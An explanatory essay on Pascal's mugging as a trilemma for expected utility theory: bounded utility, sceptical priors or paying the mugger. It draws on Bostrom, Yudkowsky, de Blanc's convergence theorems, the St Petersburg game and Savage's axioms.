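# Bounded Utility, Sceptical Priors or Pascal's Mugging: A Trilemma for Expected Utility

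## The mugger's offer and why expected utility accepts it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger with no visible means of keeping his word promises an enormous benefit, or threatens an enormous harm, and asks for a small sum. Hardly anyone thinks one should pay. But the standard theory of rational choice ranks acts by their expected utility, and it seems to require payment once the promise or threat is large enough, because a vast number multiplied by a tiny probability can still be vast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, named the case in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it as a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), published in the journal *Analysis*.

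### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. Probability in this literature usually means degree of belief, or how confident the agent is that something is true. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before considering the evidence in question. The expected utility of an act is found by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Expected utility theory's only rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

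The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

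Suppose instead that the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8. The walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the rule now recommends leaving it. To apply the rule, we need to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. This matters far more when somebody offers a quadrillion happy days than when the choice is about an umbrella.

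### Pascal loses his wallet

In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal gives him his wallet, the mugger will bring double its contents to Pascal's house the next day. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when offered ten times the contents. The mugger asks how probable it is that he will keep his promise. Pascal suggests one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet.

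Pascal replies that a probability of one in 1,000 may be about right for a repayment of 100 livres, but he thinks it far less likely that this man would bring him 20,000, and doubts that he even has that much. Pascal's credence (his degree of belief) drops as the offer rises, so he can still reasonably keep the 10 livres in his wallet.

The mugger therefore stops offering money. He knows that Pascal measures utility in happy days of life, counts 2,000 such days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit, and rejects both risk aversion and any discount for the future. So the mugger claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a quadrillion (10^15). The mugger then asks how probable it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in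 10 quadrillion.

The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 unit of utility. At the odds he gave, 1 in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected utility of 1 unit, the same as the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which raises the expected utility to 100 units. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, say the trick depends on who goes first. Pascal commits to a probability for any promise before he hears the mugger's actual promise, and the second player always wins a game of naming the higher number. In their continuation of the dialogue, Pascal refuses to quote odds until he knows the specific reward.

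That is sensible, but once the mugger has named a number, Pascal must still decide how probable it is that the mugger will deliver. He can refuse 1,000 quadrillion days only if his credence in getting them is no higher than one in 1,000 quadrillion. If the mugger then multiplies the offer by a million, that credence must shrink by a factor of about a million too. A reasonable person's prior, not good bargaining, determines whether their credence falls this steeply for every number anyone might name.

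### Short descriptions of vast numbers

Yudkowsky's original problem starts from a proposal that the prior should follow a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. This version measures a thing's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* compares two strings of equal length. One is a jumble of letters, digits and symbols, and no program much shorter than the string can print it. The other is twenty-nine "a"s followed by a "b", which a program of a few characters can print.

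A complexity prior gives a hypothesis that takes K bits (binary digits) to describe a probability of about 2^-K, so each extra bit halves the probability. In his later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky works through a hypothesis of 20 bits. Its prior is about one in a million, and to bring it to even odds the agent needs evidence that is 1,048,576 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that strong is easier to get than it sounds. Anyone who tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the result ends up believing in an exact sequence that they would have given about a one in a million chance beforehand.

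So the prior is strict, and it can still learn. Its weakness is that it charges only for the length of the program and nothing for how long the program runs or how much memory it uses, and a very short program can specify a very large number. Yudkowsky makes the point with a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised, in which a single arrow, here typed as a caret, stands for raising to a power:

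- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents 3^(3^(3^…)) that is 7,625,597,484,987 threes tall.

Each added arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3^^^^3 is related to 3^^^3 as 3^^^3 is to 3^^3. Even 3^^^3 has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10^80), but a program to compute it fits on a line or two.

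In the 2007 post, the stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix (a simulation in which we unknowingly live) to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky grants that this hypothesis is much more complex than the English sentence expressing it. A full description must include a world beyond ours that can run computations of any finite size, and a way for the stranger to direct them, so the hypothesis is far less probable than one would naively guess. But even if its probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give approximately 3^^^^3.

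The smaller numbers in *Pascal's Muggle* make it easier to see where the complexity prior fails. Suppose first that the stranger offers to save a googol lives, or 10^100. One can answer that his story takes more than 332 bits to describe, so the prior gives it a low enough probability to offset the payoff. Since 2^-332 is about 10^-100, a story of exactly 332 bits would have an expected benefit of about one life. At 400 bits, the expected benefit falls to about 4 × 10^-21 of a life.

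The stranger then raises his offer to a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. Describing the new number takes only a few more bits than describing the old one. Suppose it takes 20 more, which makes the story about a million times less probable. The reward, however, has grown from 10^100 to 10^(10^100). Even multiplying it by a probability of 10^-100 would only subtract 100 from the exponent, which is a googol. To offset the reward, the story would need a complexity on the order of a googol bits, and nobody can seriously claim that it is that complex.

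By this standard, Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's mugger offers too little. A thousand quadrillion is only 10^18, and he would readily assign a probability below one in 10^18 to the claim that a random person controls the simulation. A payoff needs at least two exponentiations, as in a googolplex, to outgrow a penalty that is itself exponential. If he is right, Bostrom's dialogue works only because Pascal grants a probability as high as one in 10 quadrillion to any promise at all, and ordinary hypotheses about a universe of 10^80 atoms should not raise the problem. Yudkowsky also complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability of success is low. Properly speaking, a Pascal's mugging needs a promise or threat that is finite but vast enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

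The problem arises even without a mugger, because it lies in the expected utility sum itself. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, observe that any passer-by has some minuscule probability of being the sort of being the mugger claims to be, so Pascal could have reason to give his wallet to strangers who have not spoken to him. If hypotheses on which one's act affects 3^^4 people dominate a decision, even less probable hypotheses about 3^^5 people will dominate those. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that under priors of this general kind the sum does not converge for an unbounded computable utility function.

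The prior could also penalise hypotheses for the running time and memory they require. Yudkowsky calls this a hack that would solve the problem, but he doubts that it is true, because such a prior might force us to conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less space to compute than real galaxies.

### Why the wager's answers do not work here

The name "Pascal's mugging" alludes to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for religious commitment. As Hájek and Jackson present it, wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so everyone who gives God's existence a positive probability, however small, should wager for God.

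Much of the resistance to this argument concerns its use of infinite utility. The standard axioms of expected utility exclude infinite utilities, because they require that if an agent prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, some chance of salvation is exactly as good as the dollar. If salvation has infinite utility, any chance of it above zero is better than the dollar. Infinite utility also gives the believer no advantage over someone who will wager only if he wins a lottery with a million tickets. A millionth of infinity is infinity, so both have the same expected utility. And for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief. When the rewards on all sides are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel.

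None of this applies to the mugger's offer, which is finite. Bostrom's Pascal admits to doubts about infinite values just before he gives in, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". A one-in-a-million chance of a finite reward has a millionth of the reward's value, as it should. Opposite possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Under Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths any more likely than paying would, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even if refusal raises the probability of the killings by only 10^-100, that difference times 3^^^^3 outweighs everything else in the calculation.

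Hájek and Jackson point out that the original wager doesn't need an infinite reward either. Its audience is finite, so someone in it has the lowest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward will make the wager worth taking even for that person.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give up the five dollars. In 2007 he worried about a machine built to follow the calculation literally, which would not dismiss the result as a person does.

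### Three options

For an agent that goes on maximising expected utility, there are three ways to respond.

An expected utility maximiser can bound its utility function with a finite ceiling and floor, so that no promise or threat counts for more than a fixed amount. The objection is that this makes it scope insensitive, meaning that it gives hardly more weight to a much larger good or harm than to a smaller one.

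It can adopt a more sceptical prior, on which the probability of a hypothesis falls at least as fast as the stakes rise. The stakes are the gain or loss in utility that depends on one's act if the hypothesis is true. One such prior is the economist Robin Hanson's leverage penalty, which makes it improbable in advance that one person's act decides the fate of very many others. The objection to such priors is that they are wishful thinking, meaning that they let the stakes, rather than evidence, determine how probable something is. The objection applies to disbelief in vast goods as much as to disbelief in vast harms.

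It can also leave both its utilities and its probabilities unchanged and pay. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists this as a separate option, in which the agent multiplies its best estimates of utility and probability and pays if the product is worth it. Philosophers call the preference behind this choice fanaticism. In Hájek and Jackson's example, a donor can either save 1,000 people from malaria for certain or fund speculative research that has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the research saves 100,000 lives in expectation, so a donor who values every life equally and without limit will fund the research and let the 1,000 people die.

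## How the three options arise

A mugger has a hold on an expected utility maximiser if he can push the product of probability and utility as high as he likes by naming a bigger number. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to an outcome, and let |U| be the size of the outcome's utility, whether it is a gain or a loss. The mugger's hold has a limit if there is some fixed number c such that

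P × |U| ≤ c

for every outcome that anyone could promise or threaten. The number c works as a maximum price. If c is one happy day, no single promise is worth more than one happy day to Pascal, and he will refuse any mugger who asks for more. If no such c exists, then for any price, however high, there is a promise that would make him pay it. Bostrom's mugger undercharged. His last offer was worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal would have given up 99 for it.

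### One inequality, three options

Dividing both sides by P gives |U| ≤ c/P, which limits how much an outcome can matter, given its probability. Dividing by |U| instead gives P ≤ c/|U|, which limits how probable an outcome can be, given how much it matters. These conditions are algebraically equivalent, but an agent can satisfy them in two ways. It can settle its probabilities first and fit its utilities to them, or settle its utilities first and fit its probabilities to them. If it settles the two independently, the inequality may fail, and the agent pays the mugger whenever it does.

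Suppose the stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives, and the agent initially estimates the probability that the stranger will do so at 10^-100. Let c be the value of one life.

- If the agent keeps the probability, a googolplex of lives can have no more utility than 10^100 lives. Nearly all the people in the promise make no difference to the decision.
- If the agent keeps the utility, the probability must be at most one in a googolplex. Written out, that is a decimal point, then almost a googol of zeros, then a 1.
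- If the agent keeps both, the promise is worth 10^(10^100 − 100) lives, and the agent will give up anything it has for it.

Letting utility grow more slowly than the number of lives helps, at best, only until the stranger raises the offer. If utility is the square root of the number of lives, the probability still has to be below 10 to the power of minus half a googol to keep the expected utility of a googolplex of lives below 1. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of lives, a googolplex of lives has a utility of one googol, and a probability of 10^-100 brings the expected utility down to exactly 1. But the stranger can then offer 10^googolplex lives, which have a utility of a googolplex, and the expected utility is enormous again.

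A ceiling on utility stops this. In principle, a utility function with no ceiling can also stop it, provided utility grows only as outcomes become less probable. This idea came out of an exchange under Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Michael Vassar had suggested counting any number of identical lives as one life, since nobody could create 3^^^^3 people who were all different. Nick Tarleton replied that the mugger can avoid the question of how lives add up by threatening "3^^^^3 units of disutility according to your utility function". The LessWrong post *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010) generalises Vassar's suggestion to meet Tarleton's version, proposing that a scenario's utility can be no larger than its complexity. Under a complexity prior, the product of probability and utility for a scenario of K bits is then at most about K × 2^-K, which is never more than a half. At 400 bits it is about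 10^-118.

Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that one could write a program that searches all possible scenarios for one to which your brain assigns a utility of −3^^^^3. That program would be little longer than a description of your brain, so the scenario it finds can't be very complex. The reply was that the search requires a way to calculate the utilities, and no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Dai accepted this. The proposal still has the odd consequence that a world containing 3^^^^3 identical copies of a happy planet must have a small utility, because it has a short description. This is scope insensitivity again, even though the proposal puts no ceiling on utility.

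The trilemma groups replies that people made separately. All three appear in the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*, but nobody there presents them as a set. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, answers each in turn. He gives a mock prize for scope insensitivity to a reader who had written that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies "doesn't feel much worse" than killing 3^^^^3. He tells another reader, who thought threats become less credible as they grow, that "the universe doesn't care". He asks a third, who had written that paying would make perfect sense to a true altruist, whether he is biting the bullet.

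### Why a limit on each product is not enough

Keeping every product below c takes care of a mugger who promises a single outcome. He could promise a gamble instead.

In the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli invented in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In the version used here, the player receives 2^n units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. This has probability 2^-n, so each outcome's probability times its utility is 2^-n × 2^n = 1, and the inequality holds for every outcome with c = 1. There are infinitely many outcomes, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite sum. An expected utility maximiser would therefore give up any finite amount of utility to play, even though the player receives 4 units or less three times out of four.

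Doubting the mugger doesn't make the expected utility finite. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man will really run the game, each product falls from 1 to 10^-16, but infinitely many of those still add up to infinity.

One answer to this game, given in the same comment under Yudkowsky's post, is that the casino's resources are finite, so the agent can put the limit in its beliefs about the world and leave its utility function unchanged. A casino that could pay out no more than a googol units could cover only 332 tosses, so a ticket would be worth 332 units. But this answer requires a more sceptical prior, because it works only if the agent's probabilities for larger casinos fall fast enough, or are zero above some size. It is also hard to combine with taking the original mugging seriously, since that mugger claims to come from a world that can run computations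 of any finite size.

An act can lack an expected utility even when the products shrink towards zero. In a variant called the Pasadena game, the player wins 2^n/n units if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered toss and loses 2^n/n units if it comes on an even-numbered one. The products are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they total about 0.69. Taking one gain and then two losses at a time (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …) gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Expected utility theory has no rule for the order in which to add up an act's outcomes, so the game has no expected utility.

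Requiring the sum of P × |U| over an act's outcomes to be finite rules out both games. The sum of P × U then has a single finite value, whatever order the outcomes are added in.

A sceptical prior keeps expected utility finite only if probabilities fall somewhat faster than the stakes rise. If the stakes are 2^n, probabilities proportional to 2^-n make every product of stake and probability the same size, as in the St Petersburg game, so the sum is infinite. Probabilities proportional to 2^-n/n² fall fast enough, because the products are then proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The Gwern.net essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a linear prior probability to bound the agent's losses. If that means a probability inversely proportional to the amount promised, it limits the expected value of any one promise but doesn't by itself make the sum finite.

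### Only a bounded utility function is safe under every prior

A utility function has a finite expectation under every probability distribution if and only if it is bounded.

Suppose first that the function is bounded, so that |U| is never more than some number B. Then the sum of P × |U| is at most B times the sum of the probabilities. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total is at most B.

Now suppose the utility function is unbounded. Then for every n there is an outcome whose utility has a size of at least 2^n. Choose a different such outcome for each n, and give the nth a probability of 2^-n. These probabilities add to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so they form a probability distribution. But each outcome's probability times the size of its utility is at least 1, so the sum that defines expected utility diverges.

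The construction adapts the St Petersburg game to the utility function. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed in 1738 that the utility of money grows as its logarithm, which gives the original game a modest finite value. Prizes that grow faster bring the problem back. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of a prize in ducats, prizes of 100, 10,000, 100 million and so on, each the square of the one before, have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The mathematician Karl Menger later pointed out that any unbounded utility function allows such a game.

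Unbounded utility can be coherent. The proof shows that for every unbounded utility function, there is some probability distribution for which expected utility is not finite, but an agent need not have that distribution. For example, if the stakes are 2^n and the probabilities are 3 × 4^-n for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the expected utility is 3. An agent with an unbounded utility function therefore has to make sure that its beliefs suit its utilities, whereas a bounded function keeps expectations finite whatever the agent believes. This makes the second option, sceptical priors, possible, but it also attracts the charge of wishful thinking.

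### What evidence can do to a finite expectation

An agent's probabilities change as it learns, so one might worry that a prior with a finite expectation could turn into something worse after a conversation with a mugger. It can't. Let E be the evidence, and let P(E) be the probability that the agent gave to it beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis h after the evidence is

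P(h | E) = P(h) × P(E | h) / P(E).

The probability of the evidence if h is true, P(E | h), is at most 1, so P(h | E) is at most P(h)/P(E). If we multiply by |U| and sum over all hypotheses, we find that the expectation of |U| after the evidence is at most the prior expectation divided by P(E). For example, if the prior expectation is 3 units and the agent sees evidence to which it gave a probability of 1 in 1,000, the new expectation is at most 3,000 units. A finite expectation therefore stays finite after any evidence whose prior probability was above zero.

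Expectations usually change by much less than this limit allows. A particular sequence of twenty coin tosses is improbable, but it normally has no bearing on anyone's fate, so it doesn't change the agent's expectations. Evidence that does bear on the stakes can change them greatly. If the stranger does something to which the agent gave a probability of 10^-20, the expectation can grow by a factor of up to 10^20. An agent with a finite expectation will therefore always have a definite answer about whether to pay, but the answer will sometimes be yes.

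### De Blanc's theorems

So far the troublesome distributions have been artificial ones. De Blanc proved that complexity priors belong among them.

De Blanc's 2007 paper treats the environment as an unknown function that takes a number and returns a number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs. It gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen, and its utility depends on the output. The prior need not be computable, but some program must be able to compute a positive lower bound on the probability of each such function. A complexity prior meets this requirement. No general method can find the shortest program for a function, but any known program is at least as long as the shortest, so its length gives a lower bound on the probability. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of trying any new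 input is undefined.

The proof needs a function that no computable function permanently exceeds. Given a numbered list of all programs, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. Suppose some computable function were greater than B from some point on. Adding a constant to it would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that one can write a program that computes its own position p in the list and outputs F(p). This program is one of the first p, so B(p) must be at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

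De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis built from program n agrees with everything the agent has observed, and for new inputs it predicts an output whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the number program n produces. The construction is mechanical, so the lower bound on the hypothesis's probability is a computable function of n, and so is the reciprocal of that bound. B exceeds this reciprocal infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have |U| of at least 1/P. Each contributes a product with an absolute value of at least 1, so the series cannot converge.

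The same argument shows that the inequality at the start of this section fails for an agent of this kind. If B overtakes every computable function, it overtakes 1/P multiplied by any constant, even a googolplex, and some products of P and B then exceed that constant. So no constant c exists, and under a complexity prior a single well-chosen hypothesis can outweigh any price.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. One such agent is AIXI, a theoretical model of an artificial agent that compares policies by their expected utility. Utility here depends on the agent's entire infinite sequence of perceptions. If utility has no computable ceiling, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If it has no floor either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

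This remains true after any finite amount of experience, because de Blanc builds his hypotheses to predict exactly what the agent has seen. If h is one of these hypotheses and E is the agent's evidence, P(E | h) is 1, so Bayes' theorem gives P(h | E) = P(h)/P(E), which is at least as high as P(h).

Under the third option, the agent leaves its utilities and its complexity prior unchanged. If its utility function meets de Blanc's conditions, paying and refusing both have undefined or infinite expected utilities, so the rule of choosing the higher one doesn't determine whether the agent should hand over the five dollars, even though in the mugger's story the agent seems bound to pay.

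De Blanc discusses several ways to avoid his theorem's conclusion. He suggests that his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about one's perception of family and friends but not about the people themselves. If utility depends directly on the world, the theorem does not apply, and whether expected utility is finite depends on the utility function. The agent could also ignore some computable environments entirely. He says that bounding the utility function may be the simplest approach, because expected utility is then certain to converge.

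Utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is a utility function equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives. This function is unbounded, but he says its expectation is finite under any policy. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* makes a similar proposal. Whether the expectation is finite depends on the prior. In de Blanc's sample prior, the ith program in a list has weight 2^-i. Specifying i takes only about log i bits, so utility grows far more slowly than probability falls. Another prior could give long programs more weight. If all the hypotheses of K bits together have a probability proportional to 1/K², and each has a utility of K, they contribute an amount proportional to 1/K to expected utility. The sum of these contributions grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

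The theorems don't rule out a sceptical prior either. An agent could start with a complexity prior and divide the probability of each hypothesis by 1 plus the size of its stakes. The new probability times the stakes then never exceeds the original probability, so the sum of these products is finite. The proof requires a computable lower limit on the probabilities, which this prior lacks. Calculating how far to reduce a hypothesis's probability requires running its program to find the stakes, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will finish. The prior has to depend directly on the stakes, because no computable rule based only on how a hypothesis is written can make its probability low enough.

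## Bounding utility: how it works and the case for it

De Blanc thought bounding the utility function might be the simplest way to keep expected utilities finite. An agent could do this in several ways. It could count every life in full up to some number and ignore any beyond it. It could give each further life slightly less weight than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit without reaching it. Or it could set a separate limit for each outcome, so that only outcomes with long descriptions can matter a great deal, and a complexity prior makes those outcomes improbable.

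### A hard cap and a smooth ceiling

With a hard cap, utility equals the number of lives saved up to a limit of, say, 10^10, which is somewhat more than the number of people alive today. Saving 20 billion lives then has the same utility as saving 10 billion. If the agent assigns a probability of 10^-100 to the stranger's promise to save a googolplex of lives, the promise is worth 10^10 × 10^-100 = 10^-90 of a life.

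Once the agent has reached a hard cap, it no longer prefers to save more people, even when it could do so for free. A smooth ceiling avoids this. One example is

U(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k),

where n is the number of lives saved, e is about 2.718, and k determines how soon the curve flattens. Each additional life raises the utility, which never reaches 1. If k is 10^10, one life has a utility of about 10^-10, 10 billion lives have a utility of 0.632, 20 billion have 0.865, and 100 billion have 0.99995. As long as n is small compared with k, the curve is almost a straight line. Saving a million people is worth only 0.005% less than a million times as much as saving one, so the ceiling would hardly affect a choice between ordinary charities.

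Now suppose a mugger asks this agent for five dollars, which is worth 0.001 lives if $5,000 can save a life. Paying lowers the agent's utility by 0.001/10^10 = 10^-13. No promise can have a utility above 1, so a promise with probability p adds less than p to the expected utility. The agent therefore refuses any promise, however large, if p is below 10^-13, but pays if p is above 10^-13 and the promise is large enough.

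The table gives the credence above which three agents would pay 0.001 lives for a promise.

| Lives promised | Utility proportional to lives | Hard cap at 10^10 lives | Smooth ceiling, k = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 1 million | 10^-9 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| 10 billion | 10^-13 | 10^-13 | 1.6 × 10^-13 |
| 1 trillion | 10^-15 | 10^-13 | 10^-13 |
| 10^100 | 10^-103 | 10^-13 | 10^-13 |

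With either kind of ceiling, the mugger gains practically nothing by raising his offer beyond a trillion lives.

The formula for the smooth ceiling has no floor, so it needs a correction before it can handle threats. For a loss of a trillion lives, n is −10^12 and the utility is 1 − e^100, or about −2.7 × 10^43. An agent that used the formula for harms would be far easier to threaten than one whose utility was proportional to lives. The simplest correction is to mirror the curve, so that losing n lives has a utility of −(1 − e^(−n/k)). A mugger who promises a vast good if the agent pays and threatens a vast harm if it refuses can then put almost 2 units of utility at stake. The agent will refuse if its credence in his claims is below 5 × 10^-14.

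### How low the ceiling has to be

A ceiling on utility stops the mugger from winning just by naming bigger numbers, but the agent may still hand over its money. When its credence p in the mugger's promise is small, an agent with k = 10^10 will give up about p × k lives for a sufficiently vast promise. That is 0.01 lives at a credence of one in a trillion, ten times what the mugger asked for, and 10,000 lives at one in a million.

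In Bostrom's story, Pascal has a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) that the mugger will deliver, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him. If his utility were capped below the value of 10^16 happy days, he would keep his wallet. With a cap of 10^20 happy days, the mugger could still make an offer worth 10,000 happy days in expectation. A cap therefore protects an agent only if the cap multiplied by the agent's credence in the mugger's promise is less than the value of what the mugger asks for.

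If an agent with the smooth ceiling starts with a credence of 10^-16 that the mugger is honest, evidence more than about 1,000 times as likely if he is honest as if he is not will raise that credence above 10^-13, and the agent will pay. That seems reasonable, since a stranger who has given good evidence of his powers should be treated differently from one who has only claimed to have them.

### A cap that depends on complexity

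Any particular number for the ceiling looks arbitrary. One could instead cap each outcome's utility at the reciprocal of its probability, which under a complexity prior is about 2^K for a scenario that takes K bits to describe. But this cap would still allow the St Petersburg game, whose expected utility is infinite.

The cap in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* is much tighter, since it limits the scenario's utility to roughly K itself. The proposal rests on the idea that the number 3^^^^3 has a short description, but a state of the world with 3^^^^3 units of disutility may not. The post applies the utility function to low-level descriptions of the world, which don't contain the mugger's words. A mugger who mentions 3^^^^3 units of disutility hasn't described a world that contains them, and his mentioning them is hardly evidence that such a world exists.

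After accepting that his first objection failed, Wei Dai tested the idea with another case. Suppose a simulation contains 3^^^^3 copies of a utopian planet and as many copies of a slightly worse one. Pressing a button turns X of the utopias into copies of the worse planet, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits. Since a random number has no short description, pressing the button makes the simulated world vastly more complex. If utility followed complexity, the agent should want to press it. The post's author replied that complexity sets only an upper limit on utility. Below that limit, making more planets worse makes the world worse, even if its description gets longer. The proposal therefore restricts the utility function without determining it, and it doesn't settle how much the agent should pay to prevent the button from being pressed.

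### Keeping an open mind

A fixed ceiling on utility keeps expected utilities finite under any prior and after any evidence, unlike a cap that depends on complexity. Without a ceiling, an agent may have to rule some hypotheses out completely. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility wonders whether opening an umbrella might start a St Petersburg game. Any probability above zero gives opening the umbrella an infinite expected gain. The agent can avoid this by giving the idea a probability of exactly zero, but then no evidence could ever change its mind, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, and a prior of zero stays at zero. If utility can't exceed 1, a credence of 10^-50 in the game adds at most 10^-50 to the umbrella's expected utility, so the agent can give the idea whatever probability the evidence warrants.

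The same approach applies to Pascal's original wager. The smooth curve approaches 1 as the number of lives grows, so it is natural to give an infinite good a utility of 1. A one-in-a-million chance of salvation is then worth a millionth as much as certain salvation, as the standard axioms require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Vann McGee argued for bounding the utility function in 1999, and that a bound also resolves the St Petersburg and Pasadena paradoxes.

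### What utility measures

Defenders of a ceiling on utility argue that it need not ignore any of the good in an outcome, because utility in decision theory represents preferences between gambles rather than amounts of good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, one can derive utilities from an agent's preferences. A representation theorem shows that if the preferences obey certain axioms, the agent acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The preferences fix this function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

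On this view, saving 20 billion people is twice as good as saving 10 billion only if the agent is indifferent between saving 10 billion for certain and having an even chance of saving 20 billion or nobody. An agent with the smooth ceiling prefers the certain option, which has a utility of 0.632, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.865 = 0.432. Nothing in expected utility theory makes this preference irrational.

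Unbounded utility also means that, for any sacrifice and any probability above zero, some outcome is so good or so bad that an expected utility maximiser would make the sacrifice for that chance of bringing it about or preventing it. So if, at some probability, no promise or threat, however large, would make the agent hand over five dollars, its utility function is bounded. Some defenders of bounded utility conclude that people who would never pay already have bounded utilities, whatever they say about the value of lives.

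That conclusion doesn't follow, since people may refuse because they believe the mugger less as his numbers grow. There is also a dispute about whether utility merely represents preferences or, as the view the Stanford Encyclopedia calls psychological realism holds, is a real quantity such as strength of desire or perceived goodness. A realist can still ask whether that quantity has a limit. Expected utility theory permits a limit, but showing that an agent's values have one requires further argument or evidence.

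### Savage's axioms

One of the best-known sets of axioms, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, does require utility to be bounded. The axioms concern preferences between acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to possible states of the world, and they yield probabilities as well as utilities. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage had not foreseen the bound, which he and Peter Fishburn discovered later.

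Fishburn's proof in effect compares two tickets for a St Petersburg game. If utility has no ceiling, such a game can pay at least 2^n units when the first heads comes on toss n. The plain ticket is for this game, and the improved ticket is the same except for a better prize if the first toss is heads.

- Any single prize is worse than either ticket. For example, a prize worth 1,024 units is worse than a game that ends after 1,025 tosses, which is worth at least 1,025 units, and the full game is at least as good as the shortened one.
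- Savage's seventh axiom implies that an act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every consequence the other might have. The plain ticket is better than every prize on the improved ticket, so it must be at least as good as the improved ticket. The same reasoning applies the other way round, so the agent must be indifferent between them.
- His sure-thing principle requires the agent to ignore the states in which two acts have the same consequences. The tickets differ only when the first toss lands heads, and then the improved ticket pays more. So the agent must prefer the improved ticket.

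The agent can't both be indifferent and have a preference, so utility must have a ceiling. A parallel argument about losses shows it must have a floor.

Someone who wants unbounded utility could give up the seventh axiom. But the first six guarantee that an agent maximises expected utility only when its acts have finitely many possible consequences, and an agent that takes every possible mugger seriously faces acts with infinitely many all the time.

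Wakker instead blames Savage's requirement that the agent rank every act, including acts with no finite expected utility. He relaxes this requirement, keeps Savage's other postulates, and obtains a theory that allows unbounded utility. It covers acts whose utility follows a normal distribution, which has no largest possible value but has a finite average. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) had already given axioms that permit unbounded utility as long as every gamble the agent ranks has a finite expected utility.

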